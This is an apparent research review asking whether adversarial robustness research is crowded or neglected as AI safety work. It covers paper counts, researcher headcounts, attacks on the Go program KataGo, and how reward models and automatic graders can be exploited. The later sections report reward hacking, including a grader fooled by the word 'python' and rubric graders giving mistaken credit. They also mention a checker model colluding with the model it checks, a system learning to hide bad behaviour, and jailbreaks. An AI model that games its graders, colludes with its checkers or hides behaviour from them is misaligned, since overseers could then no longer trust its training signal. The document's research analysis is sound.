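| Papers on adversarial examples posted to arXiv | up to September 2026 | about 16,500 |
| Papers in three clusters of robustness research | up to 2021 | 6,154 |
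| Robustness papers at three leading conferences that bear on the safety of advanced AI | 2019–2026 | 298 |

### Counting papers

The figure of 16,500 starts from Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples on arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers, often before peer review. In a reading list last updated in November 2019, Carlini (2018) described this longer list as unfiltered, with more than 1,000 papers. It had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A research group at Waseda has continued the list using a classifier, trained on Carlini's entries, that scores each new paper by the words it contains. The group includes every paper that scores at least 40%, and by 1 September 2026 it had added 2,806, or about eight a day. At that rate, a newcomer who wrote three papers a year would add 0.1% to the field's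 annual output and less than 0.02% to its total.

The classifier reproduces Carlini's choices well. On entries held back from training, it ranks a paper from his list above one from outside it 99.8% of the time. But the subject is loosely defined. The 226 papers for August 2026 include work on backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), poisoned training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A few papers seem to be there by mistake, such as one on recognising machine-written Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, which scored 71%. The number of papers about adversarial examples in the strict sense is therefore probably somewhat lower than 16,500.

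Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, found papers using a map of science that groups papers by who cites whom. The map is kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where they worked. A keyword search gave them 42 candidate clusters. After reading titles and then a sample of abstracts, they kept eight clusters containing 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability, and reward learning, which is research on getting a system to learn what its objective should be. The largest cluster had 4,406 papers, almost all about adversarial examples. Two smaller robustness clusters, with 967 and 781 papers, mixed adversarial examples with subjects such as data poisoning and software testing. Together, these three clusters held 40% of the 15,197 papers. They contained almost no papers from before 2014 and grew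 quickly from about 2017.

Toner and Acharya judged 96% of the papers in the largest cluster relevant to AI safety. But they defined AI safety broadly, as technical research that aims to identify and avoid unintended behaviour in AI systems, so nearly any paper on adversarial examples counts.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project, uses an even broader definition. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023, or around 2% of all AI research. A later table in ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles overall. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes adversarial examples, as well as fairness, explainability and the ways people interact with AI systems. ETO's staff labelled articles by hand and trained a classifier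 to imitate their labels. Articles that stress gains on a benchmark were less likely to qualify, so ETO may have left out many routine robustness papers that Carlini would have listed. These totals are therefore little help in judging how crowded robustness research is.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) gives a much stricter count. A language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine learning conferences. It put 2,328 in a category for the safety of advanced AI, and 298 of those were about adversarial robustness. Most ordinary work on adversarial examples probably went into a separate category for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The model found nine safety papers on any subject for 2019, when Carlini's list already had more than 1,000 entries. Robustness was the largest safety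 topic from 2020 to 2022, but the model counted only 105 safety papers across all topics in those years.

So most of the papers drop out once we count only those that concern advanced AI. The others may still be useful for safety, since an abstract shows what the researchers were trying to do, and a defence designed to protect road-sign recognition might work elsewhere. The survey also found that language models are poor at judging how much a paper matters for existential risk.

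### What a paper count leaves out

All these counts treat each paper as one unit of work. Waseda's list for August 2026 has separate papers on adversarial examples for object detectors in aerial photographs, satellite images, thermal images and self-driving cars. It is impossible to tell from the titles whether one method works for all four, in which case three of the papers largely duplicate the other, or whether each setting needs its own method, which would make them four separate contributions.

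A count of papers also doesn't measure their quality. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences, and a count gives each of those thirteen papers the same weight as the paper that broke them.

Researchers also differ in what they can afford to study. A count of studies gives a test on a small image classifier the same weight as a test on one of the most capable models in the world, though few universities could carry out the second. Many of those who could do it work at AI companies, which don't have to publish their findings. They are also a small group. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) put safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies.

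### Counting people

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, by the rough headcount quoted earlier, and only some of them worked on robustness. Comparing that headcount with a count of papers requires a guess about how much work a paper takes. If each takes a person-year, the 2,806 papers that Waseda added in just under a year represent nearly five times as many people as all of technical AI safety. They represent about 560 people, close to the technical AI safety headcount, if each takes a fifth of a person-year.

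The headcount also covers only organisations known for working on AI safety, so it misses academics, possibly many, who do similar work under another name. The conference survey linked only about 600 of its safety papers to a safety organisation or funder, and in 2026 only 150 out of 954. It probably missed some links, but it estimates the missing share at around 10%, which is far too small to explain the gap.

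In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech argued that academics who work on robustness should count when people judge how neglected AI safety is. At the time, advocates of AI safety work often cited an estimate that fewer than 100 people in the world were doing it. Leech pointed out that this dedicated community was small even compared with a single academic subfield. He argued that some research that makes AI systems more capable also makes them safer. Robustness was his classic example, since a system that noise can break is both less safe and less useful. He also argued that some research on the safety of existing systems should help with controlling much more advanced ones. If both overlaps exist, part of ordinary academic AI research is work on AI safety, even if the researchers don't call it that.

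To estimate how large a part, he wrote:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the fraction of that research that also helps with short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems. S is the share of academic AI research that aims directly at short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech multiplied the result by the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he estimated at 84,000 to 103,000. He then discounted their work by 80%, counting five units of relevant academic work as one unit of dedicated work.

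Even with that discount, academics would match the dedicated community if about 0.6% of their AI work were relevant. This assumes 90,000 academics and about 110 safety researchers, the number on one of the lists Leech used. Leech concluded that academics contributed at least on the same order as the dedicated community, though he had little confidence in his particular numbers. He did not think this made AI safety a low priority, because the field would still be tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable.

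Several readers thought the discount was much too small. One argued that alignment needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else will rarely help with its core problems. This reader guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value. If 110 people did 70% of it and 1,000 relevant academics did the rest, each academic would count for about a twentieth of a dedicated researcher, a discount of 95%. Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades, and the same reader named two from the safety community in 2019 alone that he considered more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he happened to come across.

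Another reader accepted that related academic work exists but doubted that it mattered, because almost any cause has some. Many academics study animals, and some of their findings bear on which animals can suffer, but nobody concludes that animal welfare is a crowded cause. A further suggestion was that the discount should grow over time, because an expanding field branches into more specialities, so a smaller share of each year's work falls near any problem the field isn't trying to solve.

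Leech is right that a researcher's motives don't affect whether a result is useful, but his total is much harder to defend. SL multiplies both terms of the formula, and nobody has measured it. Someone who thinks that almost nothing carries over from current systems to advanced ones can set SL near zero, and the estimate will then be close to zero whether there are 9,000 academics or 90,000. Leech acknowledges this. The average across all AI research is also the wrong figure for someone deciding whether to work on robustness, who needs to know how much carries over from robustness research in particular. That is easier to find out, because researchers can test a published attack or defence on another kind of system.

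### Counting approaches instead of problems

The discussion so far treats robustness as a single problem with a single group of people working on it. It may make more sense to apply the three-factor formula to each approach, because a researcher joins a particular project.

Suppose 5,000 people work on a problem, and ten of them are trying an approach that could deliver at most 1% of the benefit of solving it. One more person adds 0.02% to the field but 10% to the approach, which is 500 times as much. The approach offers at least a hundred times less benefit, so if it is as tractable as the problem as a whole, that person does up to five times as much good by joining it. Someone who assessed only the whole field would miss this advantage, and would overestimate it at least a hundredfold if they looked at the approach but forgot to reduce the scale.

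The method is easy to abuse, because any problem can be divided until nobody is working on one of the pieces. A paper on thermal images of pedestrians at night in the rain might well be the first on its topic, but the topic would not be neglected in any useful sense if methods for ordinary thermal images already worked there. The people working on a piece of a problem should be counted separately only to the extent that work on the rest of the problem doesn't help with that piece. The same question arises for SL on a larger scale.

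Two sources that considered robustness crowded as a whole also named parts of it that they thought were neglected. One is the fifth post in a series on "pragmatic AI safety" by Hendrycks and Woodside (2022), and the other is FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Between them they named five:

- **Large models.** Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that researchers rarely study the robustness of larger systems because academics lack the computing power.
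- **Attacks not known in advance.** Standard adversarial training covers only changes that the defender chose beforehand, but Hendrycks and Woodside expected that the defenders of future systems might not know what form an attack would take. They wanted research that assumed as little as possible about the attacker.
- **Large attack budgets.** They also thought that future attackers could have far more to work with than researchers usually allow for. They noted a common criticism that the field ignores large distortions of an image.
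- **Unrestricted adversarial examples.** Here the attacker may submit any input at all, with no requirement that it be close to an ordinary one. FAR AI knew of no effective defence outside toy settings.
- **Systems that resemble advanced AI.** FAR AI considered image classifiers a poor stand-in for the systems that worried it. It suggested studying large language models and programs that play games better than any human.

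FAR AI also wanted more work on guarantees that rule out only catastrophic mistakes, in line with its standard for calling robustness solved. Its example was a self-driving car that an attacker could send in circles around the block by putting stickers on road signs, but could not cause to crash. It also thought too little work had explored systems that detect an attack in progress and learn to resist it.

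The five parts overlap. An attacker who can type anything into a chatbot is making an unrestricted attack on a system that resembles advanced AI, so research on language models addresses two of the neglected parts at once. Many researchers have since taken it up. At least eight of the titles on Waseda's list for August 2026 mention jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to do what it was trained to refuse. The conference survey found 286 papers on red-teaming, the search for ways to make a model misbehave, nearly as many as on adversarial robustness itself. Language models were a reasonable example of a neglected subject in early 2023, but they no longer are. It is harder to tell from titles whether these researchers tested the largest models or small ones that anyone can download, and whether their defences work against attacks they hadn't planned for.

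Whether a newcomer should take up one of these parts also depends on why others have left it alone. Large models were neglected because they were expensive to study, which is no evidence that the work is unimportant. It is a good choice for someone at a company with the necessary computers, but a doctoral student without them would face the same obstacle as everyone else. With unrestricted attacks, the difficulty is probably measurement. There is an obvious way to score a defence against small norm-bounded changes, but not against every possible input. A newcomer might spend the first year or two working out how to measure progress, and could find it hard to publish in the meantime.

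## Why many alignment researchers gave robustness low priority

Alignment researchers had four main reasons for giving adversarial robustness low priority. Many people were already working on it, and the attacks they studied looked artificial. More capable models might become robust without any special effort. Alignment researchers also expected companies to pay for robustness, because customers want reliable products. Only the first reason is an argument from neglectedness in the usual sense, though the last two also assume that the problem will be solved without alignment researchers' help.

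### Plenty of people were already working on it

In their 2022 post, Hendrycks and Woodside gave each research area between one and three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Some of their ratings were:

| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting models to avoid gaining unnecessary power | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Getting models to state only what they hold to be true | 3 | 3 | 2 |
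| Detecting anomalies | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding hidden triggers in models | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency (understanding how models work inside) | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Robustness has the same ratings as the first two areas for importance and tractability, so it differs from them only in neglectedness. Hendrycks and Woodside knew of only a handful of people working on how to stop models from gaining power. For robustness, they pointed to the number of researchers and, elsewhere in the post, to citation counts. One robustness paper had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection had somewhat more than 1,000.

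They also thought that progress on detecting anomalies in images had been even slower than progress on robustness, possibly because fewer people worked on it. If that was the reason, having more researchers on robustness had led to at least some additional progress.

The transparency row is evidence that crowding was not the only reason alignment researchers stayed away from robustness. Transparency was rated just as crowded as robustness and less tractable, yet interpretability, which is much the same subject, remained one of the main things alignment researchers worked on. They were evidently willing to join a crowded field if they thought it was central to their problem.

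In March 2023, FAR AI gave similar ratings, low for neglectedness and low to medium for tractability. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says everyone should do what they can to solve robustness before AI transforms society. But FAR AI knew of few neglected and tractable research directions that might achieve this.

People sometimes cite a third set of ratings, which concerns a different problem. In 2020 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, scored ten research areas by how much he thought they would help prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. One of them was out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns how systems behave in conditions unlike those they were trained on. A self-driving car that learned to drive in California has this problem when it drives in snow, even if no attacker is trying to make it crash.

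Critch gave out-of-distribution robustness 5 out of 10 for neglect in 2015 and 3 in 2020, and he expected it to score 1 by 2030. But he gave it only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 8 for interpretability, so he would probably have ranked it low even if nobody had been working on it. He thought progress in the area would mostly help companies deploy AI faster, and that its researchers seldom thought hard about how their work affected society.

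His definition of neglect is more useful here than his scores. He compared an area's technical progress with how much he thought it needed, and explicitly excluded the "buzz" around it. By that definition, adversarial robustness could have thousands of papers and still be badly neglected. Hendrycks and Woodside judged neglect by the number of researchers, as most people do when they call a field crowded.

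Hendrycks himself did not see a large research community as a reason to avoid a field. In comments on *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* published in the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that the paper's problems would need thousands of researchers. He wanted more than a third of the machine learning community to work on safety. He thought safer systems would come from many small improvements, which a few people worried about extinction could not produce by themselves.

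The disagreement is about how quickly returns diminish as more researchers join a field. If a problem needs thousands of small improvements, the five-thousandth researcher may be worth nearly as much as the five-hundredth. Hendrycks didn't show that robustness is such a problem, and the many published defences that later failed are some evidence against it, since small improvements add up only if they last. But besides ranking research problems, he was trying to recruit academics to safety, and it would have been odd to tell them that the subject became less worth studying as they joined.

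### The attacks looked irrelevant

Some alignment researchers had a lower opinion of the academic work. One recalled, with some sadness, whole rooms of conference posters about variations on small norm-bounded attacks. Nearly all the posters included a claim that the work helped with AI safety or alignment, and the researcher thought nearly all of those claims were wrong.

A dangerous system, or a person misusing one, would have no reason to stick to tiny changes in pixels. As Carlini and colleagues argued, a model that fails even a norm-bounded attack is fragile, but a defence against such attacks isn't necessarily a step towards one that works against all other attacks.

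Hendrycks and Woodside gave a better argument for studying images. Attackers can use gradients to make tiny changes to pixels, but they can't change words by tiny amounts, so attacks on images were much stronger than attacks on text. Hendrycks and Woodside expected attacks to get stronger as models became more intelligent, and they wanted researchers to practise against the strongest ones available. This argument works only if the lessons from images carry over. In the same post, they listed the criticisms that little knowledge seemed to pass between image and text research, and that it was unclear how much images would matter for advanced AI.

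The researcher who complained about the posters also doubted that adversarial training was a route to safe advanced AI. One objection was that it mainly makes models more capable, because developers train away the mistakes they can see. This is mostly wrong for images, since adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The objection is stronger for language models, because Hendrycks and Woodside thought that training them on misleading examples written by people seemed to improve general ability.

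Another objection was that fixing every failure developers can see leaves only the ones they can't. The researcher also suggested that training might add new weaknesses while removing old ones, but called this a wild conjecture and was open to evidence that adversarial training reduced the total. The first claim has decent support. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), summarising earlier experiments, reports that the gains from adversarial training are largely specific to the type of attack used in training. A developer who trains and tests against the same attack will therefore get too favourable a result.

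Hendrycks and Woodside also mention a more exotic criticism. Some people argue that any two intelligent systems that can reason about each other will collude. If so, it is no use making a model that checks another model hard to fool, because it will choose to cooperate with the model it checks. The collusion claim is a very strong one about systems that don't exist yet. Even if it were true, it would not apply when the attacker is a person, or a training process that happens to find inputs the checker scores too highly.

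The complaint about the posters also weakens the argument from crowdedness. If the academics' work had nothing to do with safety, they weren't crowding the problem that alignment researchers cared about. Anyone who thinks the academics studied the wrong version of an important problem therefore has a reason to work on the right version, though someone could still consistently hold that no kind of robustness matters for safety.

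Hendrycks thought this dismissiveness was also harmful. In the same newsletter, he warned the alignment community not to sneer at people who worked on adversaries, and accused it of "textbook territorialism". Some of those people were excellent researchers who had no interest in effective altruism or its internet forums, and he thought the safety community could not grow without them.

### More capable models would be robust anyway

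In 2023, FAR AI described the assumption that models would become robust as they became more capable. This is reasonable, since an image classifier that mistakes a cat for guacamole has not learned what a cat is, and a model that understood cats as well as people do might not make that mistake. Most robustness work would then be unnecessary, because researchers trying to build better models would solve the problem along the way.

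To test this, researchers needed a system already much better than people at its task. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. They expected it to be unusually hard to beat because it is far better than any human, it learned by playing against itself and so always trained against an opponent trying to win, and it searches through possible continuations before each move.

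Their attacker was another Go program, which could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could run KataGo's neural network on any position to see how KataGo would respond, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It played against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. Go programs normally predict an opponent's replies by assuming the opponent plays as they do, but this one used KataGo's network to predict them, so it learned what KataGo in particular gets wrong.

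The first successful attacker won by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead on points, which ended the game. After training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and trained a new attacker against the patched version.

The new attacker exploited a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring, apparently without KataGo detecting the danger until too late. The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, yet it won more than 97% of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before every move.

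The program that attacks KataGo loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific blind spot. Human experts have learned the same strategy and used it to beat several superhuman Go programs without a computer's help.

The flaw might still have been easy to fix once people knew about it. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, had been trying to fix it since December 2022. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, he started about 0.1% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The retrained program beat the original attacker, but a retrained attacker could beat it.

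Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* For one, they went through nine cycles of training an attacker and then training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might judge whether a group of stones was safe by a local rule that broke down on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It played at about the level of top professionals when given plenty of search, and won two of its three games against professionals.

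All three defences failed against attackers trained specifically to beat them:

| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 version) | Larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
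| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring, by an attacker from outside the contest | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacks also took little computation. The attacker that got KataGo to give away stones used 6% as much computation as KataGo had, and the attacker from outside the nine-round contest used less than 5%. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat every earlier attacker but not the latest one. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues say the differences between these variations are subtle to a person and hardly affect how difficult the attacks are to defend against.

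The defences did help. The attacker from outside the nine-round contest won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, whereas the original attack had worked well against undefended KataGo with the same amount of search. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting KataGo against any attack that stayed the same took little computation, which suggests that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is finding that variety, since training the attackers in the nine-round contest took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways to generate attacks, training methods that pit populations of players against each other, and defences that keep learning during an attack.

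Other researchers have tried a network that combines the two designs. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested one against the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues describe that network as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable.

These experiments show that a system can be far better than people at a task and still fail in ways that a beginner would avoid. This refutes the simplest form of the assumption. But KataGo only plays Go, and FAR AI accepted that more general systems might be robust where narrow ones are not. Another test compares larger and smaller models of the same general kind, and the results so far are mixed.

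The most favourable evidence comes from *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), which studies models that pick up a task from a few examples in their instructions. It proves, for a simplified mathematical setting, that models with more capacity can withstand larger disturbances. It then tests 21 language models by mislabelling some of the examples they are given. Among models able to do the task, those with more capacity generally tolerated more mislabelling. In one family, measured tolerance rose from 0.44 in a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 in one with 1.5 billion. The paper calls this experiment a qualitative test, because swapping labels doesn't correspond exactly to the disturbances in the proof.

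For image models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a simple formula to the average success rate of attacks, in percent, on a model with x parameters:

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(x)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore lowers the success rate by about 13 percentage points. The smallest models failed nearly half the time and the largest less than 15% of the time. But the average covers random noise, geometric masks and standard sets of corrupted or restyled pictures, most of them not tailored to the model being tested. Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to fool a network, so the formula probably predicts accidental failures better than it predicts failures under deliberate attack.

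*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* summarises earlier experiments that also found a weak tendency for larger models to be more robust. The trend was clearer in adversarially trained models, though the training mostly protected them against the kind of attack it used.

The least favourable result concerns reward models, which learn to score another model's answers as a person would. Developers use those scores to train the other model, so alignment researchers are particularly interested in reward models' weaknesses. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three strong reward models from one family, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserting sentences into the text fooled the larger models more often than the smaller ones, though the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool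 overall. These results show that a larger and better model can be easier to attack, but three models from one family can't establish a general trend.

Larger models are therefore often more robust, though not reliably, and size seems to help most with disturbances that nobody has chosen carefully. Leaving robustness alone would be justified only if greater capability made failures so hard to find that a determined attacker gave up, and did so before anyone relied on these systems for something critical. In 2023 FAR AI put the chance of solving robustness before transformative AI at 20%, after it at 45%, and never at 35%. These were subjective guesses, but they came from people who thought that capability often improves robustness.

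### Companies would pay for it

Critch thought that out-of-distribution robustness would never be neglected because companies need it to sell their products. Customers would complain, for example, about a delivery robot that stops working in the rain. He made an exception for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, but expected that exception to be temporary.

Commercial pressure produces effort but not always a solution. Hendrycks and Woodside pointed out that Tesla had collected petabytes of driving data without solving the robustness problem in its cars.

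Companies have less commercial reason to protect a model against attackers than against ordinary conditions such as rain. Rain affects every customer, but an attack affects a company only if someone carries it out, and the victim may not be the customer. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy, which all customers will notice, so a company may sensibly decide to accept the risk of attack.

Wu made the same choice on a small scale with KataGo, although he was not selling anything. Most KataGo users want it to play ordinary Go well. Even after users found more variations of the ring attack, he gave only a few tenths of a percent of its practice games to such positions. Tseng and colleagues, who cared more about robustness than average strength, used 18% in their nine-round contest.

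At least one major funder, Open Philanthropy, supported robustness research rather than leaving it to companies. Around 2021 it gave MIT $1,430,000 over three years for Mądry's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It used the same phrase for several smaller grants, including $330,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for work by Dawn Song and the same amount to Carnegie Mellon for work by Zico Kolter.

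The remaining grants went to younger researchers. Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford received $330,792 from Open Philanthropy, and Cihang Xie received $265,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* lists $320,000 for Robin Jia in August 2021, for work on adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness. Open Philanthropy also gave $87,829 for Aditi Raghunathan's postdoctoral research at Berkeley. The seven grants total about $3.1 million.

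The grant pages give hardly any reasons beyond that one phrase. Open Philanthropy gave a fuller explanation for a separate gift of $100,000 to Stanford, which was for work by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr. It wrote that research on machine learning security tests how models perform in the worst case, and that this was a promising way to make sure they were "doing the right thing" in a way that generalises. It also considered Tramèr a very strong student. He was later first author of the paper that broke thirteen published defences, so at least the judgement about him looks sound.

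Open Philanthropy could have made these grants while thinking the field was crowded, because it was mostly paying academics who already knew the subject, not advising alignment researchers to switch to it. Money may also influence what an academic works on, or whether a promising student stays in the field. Open Philanthropy continued to support two of the younger researchers, with $343,235 for Raghunathan's group at Carnegie Mellon and $114,000 for two graduate students in Xie's laboratory. But a million dollars a year across seven researchers was a modest amount.

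In 2025 robustness still ranked low among people who study AI safety and security. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical research areas, and 53 rated at least one. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to show how far they agreed with two statements about each area they rated. The statement on importance was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings.

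"Adversarial robustness to perturbations" came 65th of the 76 areas with enough ratings to rank. It averaged 3.25 for importance and 3.00 for tractability, for a score of 9.75. The top area, predicting what new abilities models will gain as they grow, scored 21.25. Work closer to language models ranked higher than perturbation robustness. Defending against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in a model's input came 51st, and adversarial training to make alignment more robust came 42nd. Robustness in vision systems, the subject of most of the early papers, didn't get enough ratings to rank.

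Only four people rated adversarial robustness to perturbations, so its ranking is weak evidence of what the field as a whole believes. If one of them had rated its importance two points higher, the area would have moved up to about 56th place, which is still in the bottom half. The raters had chosen it as an area they knew about, so they were probably not biased against it.

O'Brien and colleagues did not ask about neglectedness, so the low rank can't come directly from a penalty for crowding. Crowding may have lowered the tractability score, because $10 million makes less difference in a field that already has a lot of money and people. It should not have affected the importance score, which measures what would happen if the problem were solved. Robustness to perturbations scored nearly a point and a half lower on importance than monitoring AI agents that act on their own, which averaged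 4.67. The four people who rated robustness to perturbations apparently doubted that solving it would prevent much severe harm.

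## Why others tied robustness to catastrophic risk

People who thought robustness mattered for catastrophic risk worried about models that train or check other models, failures too rare for ordinary testing to find, and people who would use a powerful model to do harm. They mostly agreed that an altered photograph of a cat was harmless. Other safety researchers often replied that there were easier ways to get the same protection than making models robust.

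### Models that train other models

FAR AI's argument starts with how developers plan to align advanced systems. Most plans involve a main system that acts in the world and one or more helper models that train or check it. A typical helper is a reward model, which learns from a sample of human judgements so that its scores can stand in for human judgement at much lower cost.

If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training pushes the main system towards giving it. This can happen without the main system planning to deceive anyone, because training searches for answers that score highly, whether or not they deserve to. Athalye's attack on the cat picture was a similar search, with an image classifier in place of the reward model.

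*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates five approaches to alignment by how much ability and incentive the main system would have to exploit its helper. FAR AI describes the ratings as subjective.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people supervise, for example by having models debate | Medium | High | High |
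| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating people, then improving by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a model with tests or inspection tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is fairly safe because the system only tries to match what people did, but this also limits it to roughly human performance. A system that consults copies of itself can perform better. It has good reason to avoid asking them questions that would make them fail, but one bad answer could spread through all the reasoning that depends on it.

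An auditing tool gives the main system no training signal, so training doesn't directly reward the system for fooling the tool. But a company that has spent heavily on a model will probably respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and testing again, rather than scrapping the model. Each attempt is another chance to produce a model that passes without being safe.

FAR AI worried less about attacks on the main system itself, because a system with good goals might be able to repair its own weaknesses. A system that had learned the wrong goals from a faulty helper would be much harder to correct.

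The argument depends on when researchers solve robustness. FAR AI forecast a 20% chance that this happens before transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale), a 45% chance that it happens afterwards and a 35% chance that it never happens. This implies an 80% chance that the AI helpers used to align the first transformative systems would still be vulnerable.

The 20% allowed for a sudden breakthrough, or for steady gains as models improved. FAR AI thought a solution afterwards was more likely because much of the world economy would then depend on vulnerable systems. Spending on defence could grow by orders of magnitude, and AI could do part of the research. There is a precedent in cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with codemakers for decades before designers found ciphers that have withstood expert attack since. The reason for the 35% was that better machine learning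 helps attackers as well as defenders. Intelligence hasn't made people immune to manipulation either, as cults show.

The 45% is a difficulty for anyone who stays out of the field because they expect others to do the work. In that case, the others solve the problem, but too late to protect the helpers.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that training on human feedback doesn't need a robust reward model. Developers can keep collecting human judgements while the main system trains. If the system starts giving answers that the reward model overrates, people will see some of them and mark them down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. It will still be wrong about many other inputs, but it only has to be right on average about the answers the system currently gives. Greenblatt concluded that poor robustness mainly increases the number of human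 judgements needed, and his understanding was that larger models tend to need fewer.

He also doubted that an exploited reward model was dangerous. A system that has learned to produce high-scoring nonsense is not much use, and its developer has a strong commercial reason to fix it. Greenblatt agreed that a system might fool the people giving the feedback, but considered that a different problem.

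Adam Gleave of FAR AI agreed that the reward model needs to be right only about answers near the ones the system already gives, but he thought reward models failed to do even that. He argued that if people had to correct most errors one at a time, developers might as well drop the reward model and use human scores directly. Ordinary adversarial training corrects errors deliberately, yet models trained that way still fail against new attacks, and Gleave saw no reason why incidental corrections would work better.

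Gleave expected the problem to get worse when developers wanted systems to outperform people. Such a system can't rely only on skills learned from human writing, so it needs much more reinforcement learning, and people may not be able to supply judgements fast enough. He also thought that rewarding bad behaviour for a while might be hard to undo, since later training might remove the behaviour or just teach the system to hide it.

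Gleave, though, thought the robustness problem was largely intractable and preferred training methods that could tolerate a weak reward model. One of his suggestions was to train the main system for a while, have people judge the results, and improve the reward model. Developers would then return the main system to its earlier state and repeat the training, so it wouldn't keep what it had learned from the reward model's mistakes. This would need more human judgements, and Gleave thought the number of extra judgements would be a good measure of how much of a problem poor robustness is.

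Experiments since then give some support to both of them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by automatic graders. Most of these graders check whether an answer is correct, as in mathematics or programming, rather than predicting what people would prefer. Random errors did surprisingly little harm. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions scored 72% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct.

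Errors that a model could learn to trigger were far more damaging. One experiment used a grader that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model trained with it got 0.6% of problems right, compared with 85.6% when the grader was correct. When a grader made this kind of mistake only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. A developer therefore can't tell from a grader's average accuracy how well it will work in training.

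Gupta and Joshi also report that one grader rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model producing them became stronger. This is a problem for Greenblatt's argument if developers improve the main system faster than its helper.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to answer medical and scientific questions while another model graded each answer against a checklist. To track exploitation, they looked every 25 training steps at the checklist items for which the model had just begun to receive credit. They used three leading models to check these items, and counted the credit as a mistake only if all three found that the answer did not meet the item.

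| Grader | Subject | Share of new credit that was mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
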